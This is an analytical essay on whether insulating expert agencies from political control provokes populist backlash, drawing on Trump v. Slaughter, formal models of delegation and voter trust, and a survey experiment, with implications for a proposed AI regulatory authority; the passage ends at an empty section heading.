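# Populist backlash against expert agencies and the prospects of an insulated AI authority

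## What it means to insulate an agency, and what US law still allows

An insulated agency is a public body whose leaders, staff or funding are legally shielded from day-to-day control by elected politicians. Central banks are a familiar example. In the United States, the model goes back to 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railroads and let the president dismiss its five members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress later gave similar protection to dozens of other bodies, including the regulators of nuclear power, consumer products and energy supply.

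Many people who worry about advanced AI want an insulated agency to make decisions about it. Such an agency may not last. Populist politicians often attack expert agencies, and one that voters cannot reach may attract even more attacks. US law has also turned against insulated agencies. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a six-justice majority of the Supreme Court ended the main legal protection for the leaders of one agency and probably for those of dozens more.

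### Five terms

*Technocracy* is government in which unelected experts make decisions on the basis of knowledge rather than electoral support. For example, a committee of economists can raise interest rates, which increases a household's mortgage payment. *Populism* is the view that politics is a struggle between a virtuous people and a corrupt elite, and that the people's will should prevail without intermediaries. A mayoral candidate expresses this view when she tells a crowd that the planning office has sold out ordinary residents, and that she will build what they want whatever the planners advise.

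The remaining terms concern what people think of an agency and what can happen to it. *Perceived legitimacy* is the public's belief that a body has the right to decide, which people can hold even while they dislike a given decision. A café owner may think her inspection grade is unfair and still hang it in the window, because she accepts that grading cafés is the town inspectors' job. *Political capture* happens when an agency survives in form but comes to serve the leader or party that has taken control of it. The inspectors might still make their rounds but fail only the cafés that hosted the mayor's opponents. This differs from capture by industry, in which inspectors go easy on restaurants, perhaps because they hope to work in the trade. *Abolition* means closing an agency by law or cutting its staff and budget until it cannot do its work. By this definition, a town that keeps its inspection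 ordinance but has only one inspector for nine hundred kitchens has abolished inspection.

### How a legislature insulates a body

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress created in 1914 to stop unfair methods of competition, combines several devices for insulating an agency. The president nominates its five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. They serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The statute lets the president dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office, the same causes Congress set for the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887.

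| Device | How it works | What it blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For-cause removal protection | The president may dismiss a leader only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty | Firing an official over a decision the president dislikes |
| Fixed and staggered terms | Each member serves a set number of years, and the terms end at different times | Replacing the whole leadership after one election |
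| Party balance | No party may hold more than a bare majority of the seats | Filling every seat with allies |
| Independent funding | The body lives on its own fees or earnings | Starving the body, or threatening to, in order to change its decisions |
| Staff tenure | Career employees keep their posts when the leaders change and can contest a dismissal | Purging the people who do the work |

Removal protection does the most to insulate an agency. In her dissent in the Supreme Court case, Justice Sonia Sotomayor explained that without it, a president can defeat party balance by firing every commissioner from the other party, cut short any fixed term, and, with enough firings, shrink a commission to its chair. She pointed to the FTC, which then had only two of its five seats filled.

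An agency's money and staff need separate protection. The Federal Reserve pays its costs out of its own earnings, but the FTC depends on Congress for its budget, and presidents can use the White House budget office to influence what such agencies do. Civil service law gives rank-and-file employees considerable protection but exempts posts that involve making or advocating policy. The 2026 Schedule Policy/Career rule extends that exemption to tens of thousands more posts.

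Even with every device in place, an agency is only partly insulated. Presidents have long chosen the FTC's chair, and the agency's priorities shifted under Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden. Custom sometimes protects an agency as much as statute does. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in his concurrence that the law on the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the financial markets, contains no formal removal protection, and that until 2026 this had generally not prevented the commission from being independent.

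### The arguments on each side

The American case for insulation began with scholars. Woodrow Wilson, in an 1887 essay long before he became president, and the law professor James Landis, in a 1938 book, argued that a modern economy had outgrown the old division of government into three branches. They thought it needed people with technical skill to turn broad laws into working rules, and that those people needed distance from politics. To explain why, Wilson compared public involvement in administration to "a rustic" handling delicate machinery, a comparison that Gorsuch, a critic of insulation, quotes in the Supreme Court concurrence.

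Modern defenders make a different case. Sotomayor argues that some decisions should depend on "judgment, expertise, and the public good" and not only on who is in office. Her dissent also notes that the Congress that created the FTC wanted "a continuous policy" that would not swing with each new president. A president faces the voters within four years, while the harm from lax oversight of a reactor, for example, may take twenty years to appear.

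Another argument for insulation is that it makes a government's commitments credible, because the government gives up the means of breaking them. A government that sets interest rates has a motive to cut them before an election, and lenders who expect this will charge more to cover the risk. If officials it cannot fire set rates instead, lenders have more reason to believe that rates will follow the state of the economy. In 1935 witnesses warned Congress that without insulation the Federal Reserve might become "a political instrumentality of the party in power". Sotomayor extends the point to regulation generally, arguing that companies and ordinary people have arranged their affairs on the understanding that favoritism will not settle every decision.

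Critics of insulated agencies object that voters cannot remove the people who decide. They trace this objection to James Madison, who told the First Congress in 1789 that the lowest officers should depend on the president, and the president on the community, in a "chain of dependence". Alexander Hamilton argued that putting several people in charge of the executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Chief Justice John Roberts restated both arguments for the Supreme Court majority, reasoning that if one elected person answers for everything, the public knows "whom to blame—and whom to fire".

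The objection has come from both parties. Franklin Roosevelt, a Democrat who built agencies, assembled a committee that complained in 1937 of a "headless 'fourth branch'" of irresponsible bodies. Critics also do not accept that experts would decide neutrally if left alone. Gorsuch writes that policy almost always means trading one value against another, and that technical skill does not settle such trades. Roberts adds that an agency free of the president tends to fall further under the sway of Congress, so insulation shifts political control without removing it.

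William Humphrey's career lends these doubts some support. He was a former Republican congressman with ties to lumber interests that the FTC had investigated, and he joined the commission in 1925 after a failed run for the Senate. As a commissioner, he told newspapers that the FTC was a "bureaucracy gone insane". Roosevelt, who wanted a commissioner sympathetic to the New Deal, fired him without stating a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, his executor sued for the back pay, and in 1935 a unanimous Supreme Court ruled for the estate in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. The precedent that protected expert commissions for ninety years thus arose from the firing of a party loyalist who was hostile to his own agency. Removal protection helps officials stay in office, but whether they are experts depends on who appoints them. This weakens the argument from expertise more than the argument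 from commitment, which requires only that officials be hard to fire.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

When Donald Trump began his second term in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named a new chair, and the outgoing chair resigned, as is customary, leaving two commissioners from each party. In March he fired both remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and that the Constitution allowed him to remove them. He did not allege neglect or malfeasance. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which considered itself bound by *Humphrey's Executor*. The Supreme Court suspended the district court's order and took the case before the appeals court ruled.

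On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump, holding the FTC's removal protection unconstitutional and overruling what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. That 1935 ruling had rested on the idea that the FTC's duties were "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", so its members exercised no part of the executive power. Roberts answered that they plainly exercise it, since they write rules with the force of law under some 80 statutes, try cases in-house, and sue companies in federal court, where they won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025. He reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who cannot do all the work himself and must therefore be able to dismiss those who do it in his name.

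Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, first disputed the history. The Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, she wrote, and for 140 years Congress and presidents of both parties had built agencies on the view that Congress could limit removal. More fundamentally, she accepted the value of accountability but denied that it outranks continuity and impartiality. An official who serves at the president's pleasure has reason to flatter him, and the Framers' generation knew it. The law already let a president remove a commissioner for doing the job badly, but not for doing it in a way he disliked.

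This dispute is about constitutional structure and doesn't settle whether voters resent insulated bodies, which is the question an AI authority's fate would depend on. But Gorsuch's concurrence bears directly on what happens after an attack. Congress gave these commissions broad powers, he argues, probably on the assumption that no president would control them. Now that the protection is gone, the president controls those powers. Congress would need new legislation to take them back, and because a president has good reason to veto it, recovering powers granted by a simple majority may take two-thirds of both houses. A president who wants to capture a commission can now begin without a new statute by dismissing its members by letter, though he still needs the Senate's consent to fill the empty seats. Trump has also fired Democratic members of agencies that, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme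 Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), protect people from discrimination at work and from unsafe toys.

The one exception so far came the same day in *Trump v. Cook*. *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that a 5–4 majority upheld for-cause protection for Federal Reserve governors, based on the independence of the early national banks. The majority also let Lisa Cook keep her seat while she contests her dismissal.

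*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for legislators, gives the fullest account of what Congress may still do. The *Slaughter* ruling covers only the FTC, though similar job protections at other agencies now look vulnerable. The justices did not decide the status of specialized courts such as the Tax Court. They also left standing, without endorsing, older precedents that allow job protection for lower-ranking officers, and much of civil service tenure depends on those precedents. A body that only investigates and reports to Congress may still be independent. But under the majority's broad test, an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. A regulator that licenses companies, or orders them to stop an activity, would almost certainly meet that test.

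Congress can also set rules for how an agency makes decisions. It can require a quorum, which prevents a few members from acting alone, or a supermajority, which on a party-balanced commission requires support from at least one minority member. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may prevent an agency from acting quickly, or at all. Once removal protection is gone, a president who fires the minority members leaves the agency unable to act for anyone, including the president. Rules that Congress meant to guard against capture would then let a president effectively abolish the agency by leaving its seats empty.

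### The hypothesis

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a system that can do most mental work as well as people can. An AGI authority would be a public body with power to license, inspect or halt the most capable AI systems. In some versions it would also run such systems itself.

The claim that insulating this body would defeat its purpose is a claim about a sequence:

1. **Insulation.** A legislature gives experts power over AI and puts them beyond the reach of ordinary politics.
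2. **Resentment.** People who bear the costs of the experts' decisions find that they cannot vote them out, and come to resent the body as well as the decisions.
3. **Partisan distrust.** One party takes up the grievance, and its supporters learn from their leaders to distrust the body.
4. **Attack.** That party wins office and turns on the body with dismissals, budget cuts, lawsuits or new legislation.
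5. **Capture or abolition.** The body ends up serving its attackers, or it can no longer do its work.

The language of stage three is already in use. In *Supreme Court Deals Massive Blow to the Deep State*, an article for the conservative Daily Signal, Lucas and O'Neil (2026) wrote that the 1935 precedent "insulated deep state actors" from the president.

Each link can fail. Most people may never notice the body, or may notice it and approve. Neither party may take up public resentment of it, or that resentment may be equally common in both. A party that campaigned against the experts may find them useful once in office. An attack may stall in the courts, or end in reforms that leave the body stronger than before. The chances of failure also compound. If each of the four steps between stages had a 70 percent chance of happening once the previous stage had been reached, all four would happen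 about one time in four.

An agency can also come under attack without any popular revolt. Roosevelt fired Humphrey from the FTC because he wanted his own man there, and Trump cited his priorities and his reading of the Constitution when he fired Slaughter from the same commission. A list of agencies that presidents have seized or emptied is therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis unless resentment of the agencies' insulation helped cause the attacks.

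## Why handing power to experts can produce a revolt against them

Presidents can seize an agency for reasons of their own, as Roosevelt and Trump did at the FTC, so the hypothesis must explain how insulation itself could turn people against experts. Michael Zürn, a political scientist in Berlin, blames policies that voters cannot reverse. Gabriele Gratton, an economist, and Jacob Edenhofer, who studies politics at Oxford, blame majorities that use experts to protect themselves against losing office. Gratton and another economist, Barton Lee, blame a breakdown of trust between voters and the officials who serve them.

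### Policies that voters cannot reverse

Michael Zürn's *How Non-Majoritarian Institutions Make Silent Majorities Vocal* (2021) starts with the settlement Western democracies reached after the Second World War. Unions accepted open trade, and exporters accepted a welfare state that cushioned workers against it. With that conflict largely settled, the big parties of left and right moved toward the center, and voters came to trust them less. In the United States, the share of people who said politicians care what people think fell from over 70 percent in 1958 to just over 30 percent in 2004.

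Governments then moved decisions to what Zürn calls non-majoritarian institutions: central banks, constitutional courts, regulatory agencies and international organizations. Voters do not elect these bodies, elected officials do not manage them, and their members justify decisions by claiming to know better. Politicians had several motives. People trusted judges and central bankers more than parties, and an outside body could take the blame for an unpopular compromise. Foreign investors wanted assurance that the next government would not change the rules, and each party wanted to restrain its rivals.

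The transfer favored one side. Courts defended individual rights against majorities, central banks put low inflation first, and international bodies pressed governments to comply with rules on trade and borders. Voters who wanted tighter borders could elect a new government and find that other institutions made the decision. Zürn argues that these voters turned on the institutions because they felt that no election could change the outcome, and that dislike of the policies alone would not have caused a revolt. Chatham House, a London policy institute, similarly describes populism as a reaction to forty years in which governments moved powers from national legislatures to courts, central banks and supranational bodies.

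Zürn examined whether the transfer of power to unelected bodies preceded the rise of populism in sixteen democracies. He built an index from the number of policy sectors with a regulatory agency and the authority of international organizations. The index more than doubled between the late 1970s and the early 2000s, and the vote for authoritarian populist parties began to climb in the 1990s. This timing is consistent with a backlash, but the correlation between the index and the populist vote is only 0.227, so one accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Two quantities that both rise over several decades will often correlate even if neither causes the other. Zürn calls the study a plausibility probe and says that it does not rigorously test the causes. The index also does not measure how firmly the law shields each agency, which a test of the insulation hypothesis would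 require.

Zürn's data on political slant also show that insulation cannot explain all of the distance between rulers and ruled. He used 11,810 public claims about borders and international authority, scored from 1 (most open) to 4 (most closed). Judges and experts averaged between 1.6 and 1.7, more open than legislators, who averaged about 2.1. But executives, a group that includes national governments, scored in the same range as the experts, even though voters can remove a government.

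Yascha Mounk (2018), in *The Undemocratic Dilemma*, accepts much of this diagnosis but doubts that returning power to the people would solve the problem. He argues that governments mostly created expert bodies to deal with real problems, such as pollution and nuclear proliferation, whose details few citizens or politicians could master. He therefore sees a "technocratic dilemma". If democracies return these powers to elected politicians, they put minority rights at risk and still lose public support when government performance suffers. Leaving the powers with experts breaks the promise that the people rule and makes a populist rebellion more likely.

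Mounk says elected legislators also do a poor job of turning public opinion into policy, partly because of donors and lobbyists. Spending on lobbying in the United States rose from about $1.6 billion in 2000 to about $3.2 billion in 2015. So closing the agencies would not be enough to put voters in charge.

### Delegation as insurance against losing office

Zürn's account doesn't explain why the winners would hand a policy choice to someone else. A majority that controls the legislature can already get the policy it wants, so it seems to gain little by delegating. Gratton and Edenhofer suggest a reason in an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago business school publication.

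The article gives an example in which 100 voters must choose between two policies. Sixty voters get a benefit of 11 from policy A and 10 from policy B. The other forty get 0 from A and 10 from B. Under majority rule A wins, with a total benefit of 60 × 11 = 660. Experts who maximize total welfare would choose B, which yields 60 × 10 + 40 × 10 = 1,000. The article prints these totals as 66 and 100, a tenth of the correct figures. Choosing B instead of A takes one point from each voter in the majority and gives ten to each voter in the minority.

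The sixty might still want the experts in charge, because they could lose their majority. Suppose the other side would then impose a policy that leaves each of the sixty with 0. Under majority rule, each can expect 11 multiplied by the chance of staying in the majority, while under the experts each gets a certain 10. In this extension of the article's example, the experts are the better choice unless the chance of staying in the majority exceeds 10/11, or about 91 percent. But the sixty have little reason to protect today's policy this way if the next decade's politics will be about a different issue.

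Gratton and Edenhofer describe three regimes that can result in the long run:

- **Stable technocracy.** Majorities change often, and the experts' decisions favor different groups at different times. Every majority wants the insurance, and none cancels it.
- **Stable majoritarian democracy.** The majority expects to last, or the important issues change quickly, so hardly anyone delegates.
- **Technocratic-majoritarian cycles.** Majorities are moderately secure, the same issue stays important, and the experts keep favoring the same people. That group delegates whenever it holds power, and its opponents take the power back whenever they win.

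They believe that the United States, and perhaps most Western democracies, are now in such a cycle. Their account also implies that some insulated bodies are safer than others. Edenhofer and Edenhofer, in slides for the science ministry of the German state of Brandenburg, distinguish majorities that delegate to protect themselves from their own temptations from those that delegate to entrench their interests before they lose power. A new government has good reason to abolish a body that its opponents created to entrench their interests, but less reason to abolish a central bank that also protects it from its own temptation to cut interest rates before an election.

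UNSW BusinessThink's *The democracy seesaw* describes a German case from the research. In 2009 both main parties backed a constitutional "debt brake" that limits federal borrowing to 0.35 percent of GDP. In late 2023 the Constitutional Court interpreted the rule strictly, which wrecked the budget of a coalition that included the Social Democrats and contributed to the coalition's early end. The Social Democrats, who had helped introduce the brake, pushed for its reform. This fits the theory well, since a party turned against a rule once it expected to keep losing under it. But it was hardly a populist revolt, because an established party sought the change by ordinary means. Later majorities can take back power this way without anyone attacking experts as an elite.

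Gratton and Edenhofer assume that experts maximize social welfare. They admit that this is idealized, but it is useful because if even flawless experts provoke a backlash, bias cannot be the whole explanation. They call technocratic democracies "victims of their own success", UNSW BusinessThink reports. But real experts can be biased, and voters cannot easily tell a biased decision from a fair sacrifice. *Expert Captured Democracy*, a formal analysis of elections, drops the assumption that experts serve social welfare. In its model, a biased expert who endorses parties can lead politicians to serve the expert's interests at voters' expense, while an expert who argues publicly for policies helps voters by making policy respond to information.

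Gratton seems to give failure more weight elsewhere. The podcast The Argument summarizes his view of the backlash as "a democratic response to elite failure". The distinction matters for preventing a revolt because experts who fail can improve, while those who succeed by protecting a minority would have to change whom they protect to satisfy the majority.

### A model of trust between voters and experts

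*Drain the Swamp* (Gratton and Lee, 2025) explains the revolt without a conflict between majority and minority. Its model has one voter, who agrees with the experts that, once the facts are known, government should act in an emergency and otherwise leave people alone. They differ only in whether they fear needless action or a failure to act more. For example, officials who can close restaurants during an epidemic have secure salaries and lose little from a needless closure, while a waiter loses his wages. The officials will therefore want to close restaurants at a lower level of risk than the waiter would.

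In each period of the model, there may be an emergency. The experts receive a private signal about whether there is one, which may be wrong, and decide whether to announce an emergency policy. The voter may then learn what the signal was. She can let the policy go ahead or "drain the swamp" by replacing the experts with novices, but she cannot cancel the policy directly. Novices never announce emergency policies and need one period to become experienced. Before any of this happens, the voter would want the experts to act if and only if they detect a threat. Gratton and Lee call this rule the experts' mandate.

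| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| κ | Competence | Probability that the experts' signal is correct | 0.7 or 0.9 |
| η | Effectiveness | Extra public services that experienced staff provide, compared with novices | Varies |
| α | Hawkishness | Experts lose 1 from a missed emergency but only 1 − α from a needless emergency policy | 0.95 |
| π | Threat frequency | Probability of an emergency in each period | 0.4 |
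| τ | Transparency | Probability that the voter learns the signal after an announcement | 0.35 |
| δV | Value of the job | What the experts gain in future by keeping their posts (δ = 0.05, V = 1) | 0.05 |

The values for α, π, τ, δ and V come from Gratton and Lee's illustration. The results below are new calculations using their formulas and do not appear in their paper.

The voter's decision comes first. Let ν be her estimate of the chance that an emergency exists. She gains 1 when the policy fits the facts and 0 when it does not. If she keeps the experts, the emergency policy goes ahead, which is right with probability ν, and she also keeps their better services. Her expected gain is ν + η. If she removes them, the policy stops, which is right with probability 1 − ν. The future is the same either way, because the novices will have learned the job by the next period. She therefore removes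 the experts when

1 − ν > ν + η, or, rearranged, ν < (1 − η)/2.

If η is 0.3, for example, she removes the experts when she puts the chance of an emergency below 35 percent. The better they are at their everyday work, the more doubt she will tolerate.

The experts must decide what to do when they detect nothing. With competence of 0.7, this happens in 54 percent of periods: 42 percent in which all is well and 12 percent in which they have missed an emergency. The chance of an emergency when they detect nothing is thus 0.12/0.54, or 0.22. The voter would not want to act at that probability, but the experts would, because they mind a missed emergency twenty times as much as a needless policy.

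However, they could lose their posts. Staying quiet is worth (0.05 × 0.78) + 0.05, or about 0.09, to them. Announcing an emergency is worth 0.22 + 0.05, or 0.27, if they keep their posts. If the voter removes them only when she learns the truth, they keep their posts 65 percent of the time, so announcing is worth about 0.18. Because that is more than staying quiet is worth, they announce an emergency that they have not detected.

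Whether a voter then dismisses the experts depends on η. A voter who learns that the experts detected nothing puts the chance of an emergency at 0.22, so by the removal rule she dismisses them only if η is below 0.56. A voter who learns nothing, but knows that the experts announce an emergency every time, has only the base rate of 0.4 to go on, so she dismisses them only if η is below 0.2. These two cut-offs separate three of the model's four regimes. The fourth, responsive democracy, requires more competent experts.

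| Regime | Conditions in the example | What the experts do | What the voter does | Removals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technocracy | κ = 0.7, η above 0.56 | Announce an emergency every period | Keeps them even when she learns that they detected nothing | None |
| Informed populism | κ = 0.7, η from 0.2 to 0.56 | Announce an emergency every period | Removes them when she learns that they detected nothing | 19% of periods |
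| Preemptive populism | κ = 0.7, η below 0.2 | Announce every detected threat, and sometimes announce without one | Also removes them some of the time when she has learned nothing | 36% of periods if η = 0.1 |
| Responsive democracy | κ = 0.9, η below 0.86 | Announce an emergency only when they detect a threat | Has no reason to remove them | None |

The 19 percent is the chance that the experts detect nothing (0.54) multiplied by the chance that the voter finds out (0.35). Preemptive populism does more damage, because the voter sometimes dismisses experts who have done what she wanted. With η at 0.1, she does this in about 15 percent of all periods. These dismissals go against her own interest, but she has no way of knowing that because she can't see the signal.

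More competent experts behave differently because they trust their own all-clear signals. At a competence of κ = 0.9, the chance of an emergency after an all-clear signal drops from 22 to 7 percent. An unjustified announcement is then worth about 0.08 to the experts and staying quiet about 0.10, so they keep to their mandate. They start doing so at a competence of about 0.86. Above about 0.93, experts and voter would agree on what to do after any signal, so the voter would have no reason to discipline the experts.

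Greater transparency can have the same effect. At κ = 0.7, and with η below 0.56, the experts return to their mandate once the voter's chance of learning the signal exceeds about 0.67, nearly double the original 0.35. That may be a hard standard for an AI regulator whose evidence few outsiders could check. A smaller increase in transparency can backfire. Under informed populism, raising it from 0.35 to 0.6 increases the share of periods with a removal from 19 to 32 percent, because the voter catches the experts more often but does not yet deter them.

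Gratton and Lee find that making the experts less hawkish is the only reform that never increases removals. This could be done, for instance, by recruiting from a wider range of backgrounds or by narrowing the gap in job security between public and private workers. In the example, experts with competence of 0.7 would keep to their mandate if α fell from 0.95 to below about 0.84. In this argument, job protection makes officials harder to remove and may also make them less sensitive to the burdens their decisions place on everyone else.

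### When insulation starts the cycle and when it slows it

Gratton and Lee add insulation to the model as ι (iota), the probability that the voter fails when she tries to remove the experts. The effect of raising ι depends on how the experts and the voter were behaving beforehand.

In a responsive democracy, insulation can cause the revolt it was meant to prevent. For experts with competence of 0.9 and effectiveness between 0.2 and 0.86, insulation changes nothing while ι stays below about 0.46. The risk of dismissal still deters them from announcing an emergency when they detect nothing, and the voter never tries to remove them. Above that level, the risk no longer deters them, and they announce an emergency in every period, including the 58 percent in which they detect nothing. The voter tries to remove them whenever she finds out, in about 20 percent of periods, and just past the threshold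 she succeeds in about 11 percent of periods. Gratton and Lee prove that such a threshold exists for every responsive democracy in which experts and voter would disagree after a clear signal.

Under informed populism, the same reform reduces removals. The experts already announce an emergency every period, so protection cannot lead them to do it more often. The voter remains just as dissatisfied and tries to remove them just as often, but if half of all attempts fail, removals in the κ = 0.7 example fall from 19 percent of periods to about 9 percent.

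Preemptive populism first rises and then falls as insulation (ι) increases. With κ at 0.7 and η at 0.1, moderate insulation makes the voter try to remove the experts more often, to make up for the attempts that fail. Successful removals rise from 36 percent of periods at ι = 0 to 42 percent as ι approaches 0.33. At that point she can no longer discipline the experts. They announce an emergency every period, she tries to remove them in 84 percent of periods, and successful removals jump to about 57 percent. Further insulation reduces removals, but they fall below 36 percent only when ι passes about 0.57.

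A legislature that could make experts almost impossible to remove would therefore see very few removals, whatever regime it started with. Gratton and Lee still regard this as a failure, because the experts ignore their mandate and the voter keeps trying to dismiss them. Their results support a limited form of the hypothesis. Insulation is most clearly self-defeating when the public can already discipline its experts and the law then takes away too much of that power.

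The voter in Gratton and Lee's model reacts to how experts behave once they are insulated, and doesn't object to the insulation itself. Zürn's voters resent being unable to change the policy. A strongly insulated agency that behaved impeccably would therefore satisfy Gratton and Lee's voter but might still anger Zürn's. Experiments on trust can examine this difference directly.

The exact thresholds deserve little weight. The illustration assumes that keeping their jobs is worth only 0.05 to the experts, a twentieth of what they lose from a missed emergency. If it were worth a little over 0.30, experts with competence of 0.7 would keep to their mandate without any reform. In the model, novices also become experienced in a single period, while an agency that loses its senior scientists may take many years to recover. Gratton and Lee find that when novices learn more slowly, the voter loses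 more by removing experts, which gives the experts more power and makes technocracy more likely.

### Voters first or leaders first

Gratton and Lee study why voters would want anti-elite leaders. Their model includes no politicians and does not explain where such leaders come from. To check whether people who distrust officials tend to support these leaders, they used European surveys from 2017 to 2022, with about 27,000 to 39,000 respondents depending on the test. Within the same country and year, people with less confidence in the civil service were more likely to support parties that campaign against elites.

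The link weakened when Gratton and Lee controlled for more attitudes. The coefficient on distrust of the civil service fell from 5.8, with controls for economic views, to 2.3 when they added left-right ideology and confidence in parties and parliament, while the coefficient on distrust of parliament was 5.5. Much of the hostility thus seems to be directed at politicians, who are not insulated from elections. Gratton and Lee also acknowledge that the surveys show only a correlation. People may support an anti-elite party because they distrust officials, or they may have learned the distrust from the party.

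Italy provides better evidence that incompetence in government leads to populism. Gratton and Lee cite a study by Boffa, Mollisi and Ponzetto, who found that poorly run municipalities increased support for the anti-elite Five Star Movement in national and European elections. But the study is about incompetent politicians, so it cannot show what happens when the incompetent people are experts whom voters cannot remove.

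The rival view is that leaders create the revolt and the public follows. Mounk cites the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, who showed that most American voters barely pay attention to politics. Such voters are unlikely to know who can dismiss a commissioner, let alone whether an agency has kept to its mandate. They may rely instead on a *partisan cue*, a signal from their party's leaders about whom or what to trust. A leader attacks an agency because he wants to control it or needs an opponent, and his supporters come to distrust it.

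Zürn's evidence does not rule this out. He criticizes cultural explanations of populism partly because cultural conflict may have intensified only after populist parties rose, and the same could be true of distrust of experts. He also points out that the Alternative for Germany, a populist party, rails against "system parties" and the "political class". This shows what the party's leaders chose to attack, but their voters may not have already resented those targets. Other leaders have chosen differently. Gratton and Lee note that Rafael Correa, Ecuador's populist president, promised to bring in outside experts to make the bureaucracy more competent.

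The public is also not uniformly hostile to expert rule. Eri Bertsou's *The Demand for Expertise* cites growing evidence that citizens ask for more independent expertise in political decisions. In half of Zürn's sixteen countries, people had more confidence in the courts, the European Union and the United Nations than in parties, parliaments or governments.

Still, leaders need existing discontent to draw on. Mounk suggests that voters may tune out because they expect the system to ignore them, so inattention doesn't necessarily mean they are content. Zürn reports European survey data in which people who feel they have little say are more likely to vote for populist parties. This too is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if leaders exploit a grievance more easily than they invent one.

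The two views lead to different advice. If leaders start the revolt, weakening an agency's protection would do little to prevent it and would make the agency easier to seize. If voters start it, giving them more control might remove the cause. The order of events can help show which view is right. If voters start the revolt, distrust should rise among the people hurt by the experts' decisions, whichever party they support, before any politician takes up their complaint. If leaders start it, distrust should appear after they attack the experts, and mainly among their own supporters.

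## Does insulation raise or lower public trust?

In *Legitimizing Agencies* (2024), a study with 9,078 American participants, Brian Feinstein found that telling people that politicians cannot punish an agency's experts slightly raised their opinion of the agency's decisions. If insulation itself made people resentful, this information should have lowered their opinion. Feinstein also found that control by the president had no consistent effect.

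### What protecting the experts did to ratings

Each participant read one of three short accounts of a federal agency's decision. In the first, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau banned most loans with annual interest above 36 percent. In the second, the Department of Transportation limited truckers to ten hours' work a day. In the third, the Environmental Protection Agency let power plants release 10 percent more air pollution to lower energy costs. Feinstein randomly varied whether the decision was made under Trump or Biden, and recruited equal numbers of people who had voted for each man in 2020. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the decision was legitimate, from 1 to 7. Feinstein left "legitimate" undefined to learn what ordinary people associate with the word.

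The accounts also described the agency differently. Some participants read that the law requires the agency to hire for training and expertise without considering political views, and forbids it to punish or fire employees who disagree with political leaders. They also read that these employees had written the policy and a technical report explaining it. Other participants read that the president chooses a leader who shares his views, can fire that leader at any time, and had called for the policy in a speech before White House aides approved it. Feinstein also wrote an "active control" of the same length, with neutral facts about how regulations work, because a longer text might make an agency seem more thorough.

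| Decision | Bare account | Active control | Protected experts | Presidential control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFPB bans high-interest loans | 5.31 | 5.44 | 5.66 | 5.17 |
| DOT limits truckers' hours | 5.52 | 5.57 | 5.76 | 5.53 |
| EPA relaxes pollution limits | 3.39 | 3.42 | 3.65 | 3.59 |

Protected experts raised the average rating over the active control by 0.22 points for the CFPB, 0.19 for the DOT and 0.23 for the EPA. These gains are 0.12 to 0.15 of a standard deviation, below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call a small effect. All three are statistically significant, though the EPA result only just passes the usual threshold. Feinstein also tested a version in which the agency invited public comments, which produced smaller and less certain gains.

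The decision seems to have mattered far more than protecting the experts. The EPA's ratings were about two points lower than the other agencies' in every version, among both Trump and Biden voters. Feinstein suspects that participants disliked the policy, since 80 percent of Americans in a 2020 Pew poll wanted tougher limits on power plants' carbon emissions. He did not test a popular EPA decision, so some of the gap may reflect opinions of the EPA itself. But if the policy explains most of the gap, protecting the experts offset only about a tenth of the drop caused by an unpopular decision.

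Two studies that Feinstein cites also suggest that fair procedure has a limited effect. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues found that Europeans' willingness to accept decisions by local school administrators depended less on fair procedure than on getting the outcome they wanted. Amy Gangl found that fair procedure in Congress did less for legitimacy when the issue was highly charged. Truckers' hours are not a highly charged issue, and Feinstein acknowledges that people may respond differently when, for example, an agency restricts an abortion pill.

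Protecting the experts also did not measurably increase support for the policies. This fits the distinction between perceived legitimacy and agreement, but few participants seem to have separated the two by much, and people who disliked a decision usually thought it less legitimate too. In the versions with protected experts, public comment or presidential control, legitimacy averaged 4.92 and support 4.57, and the two ratings had a 0.83 correlation.

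### What the experiment leaves out

The accounts of protected experts combined merit hiring, protection from firing and a technical report, so Feinstein cannot tell which of the three raised the ratings. The accounts also concerned ordinary staff, and participants did not learn whether the president could fire the agency's head, which was the issue in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The result is therefore better evidence about civil service tenure than about for-cause protection for commissioners.

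Feinstein ran the active control in 2023 and everything else in 2022, so events between the two years could have affected comparisons with that control. The comparison with the bare account avoids this problem, and it showed larger gains of 0.24 to 0.35 points. The sample is a more lasting concern because participants were younger and richer than the population, and 62 percent had at least a bachelor's degree. They were recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Such people may be more willing than others to trust experts.

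Feinstein thinks the true effect of expertise may be larger than he measured, because many people already assume that experts write the rules. In a separate check, reading about protected experts raised participants' ratings of how much expertise the agency had used by only about 0.3 points, while reading about presidential control raised ratings of the president's influence by about 3.6. This could also mean that participants learned little about expertise and were responding to the ban on political hiring and firing.

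For this question, the study's largest gap is that nobody in the accounts attacked the agency. Each account mentioned critics of the policy, but no politician told readers that the experts had no right to decide. Feinstein measured how people judge an insulated agency before a campaign against it, so his results don't show whether their good opinion would survive one.

### Presidential control and party loyalty

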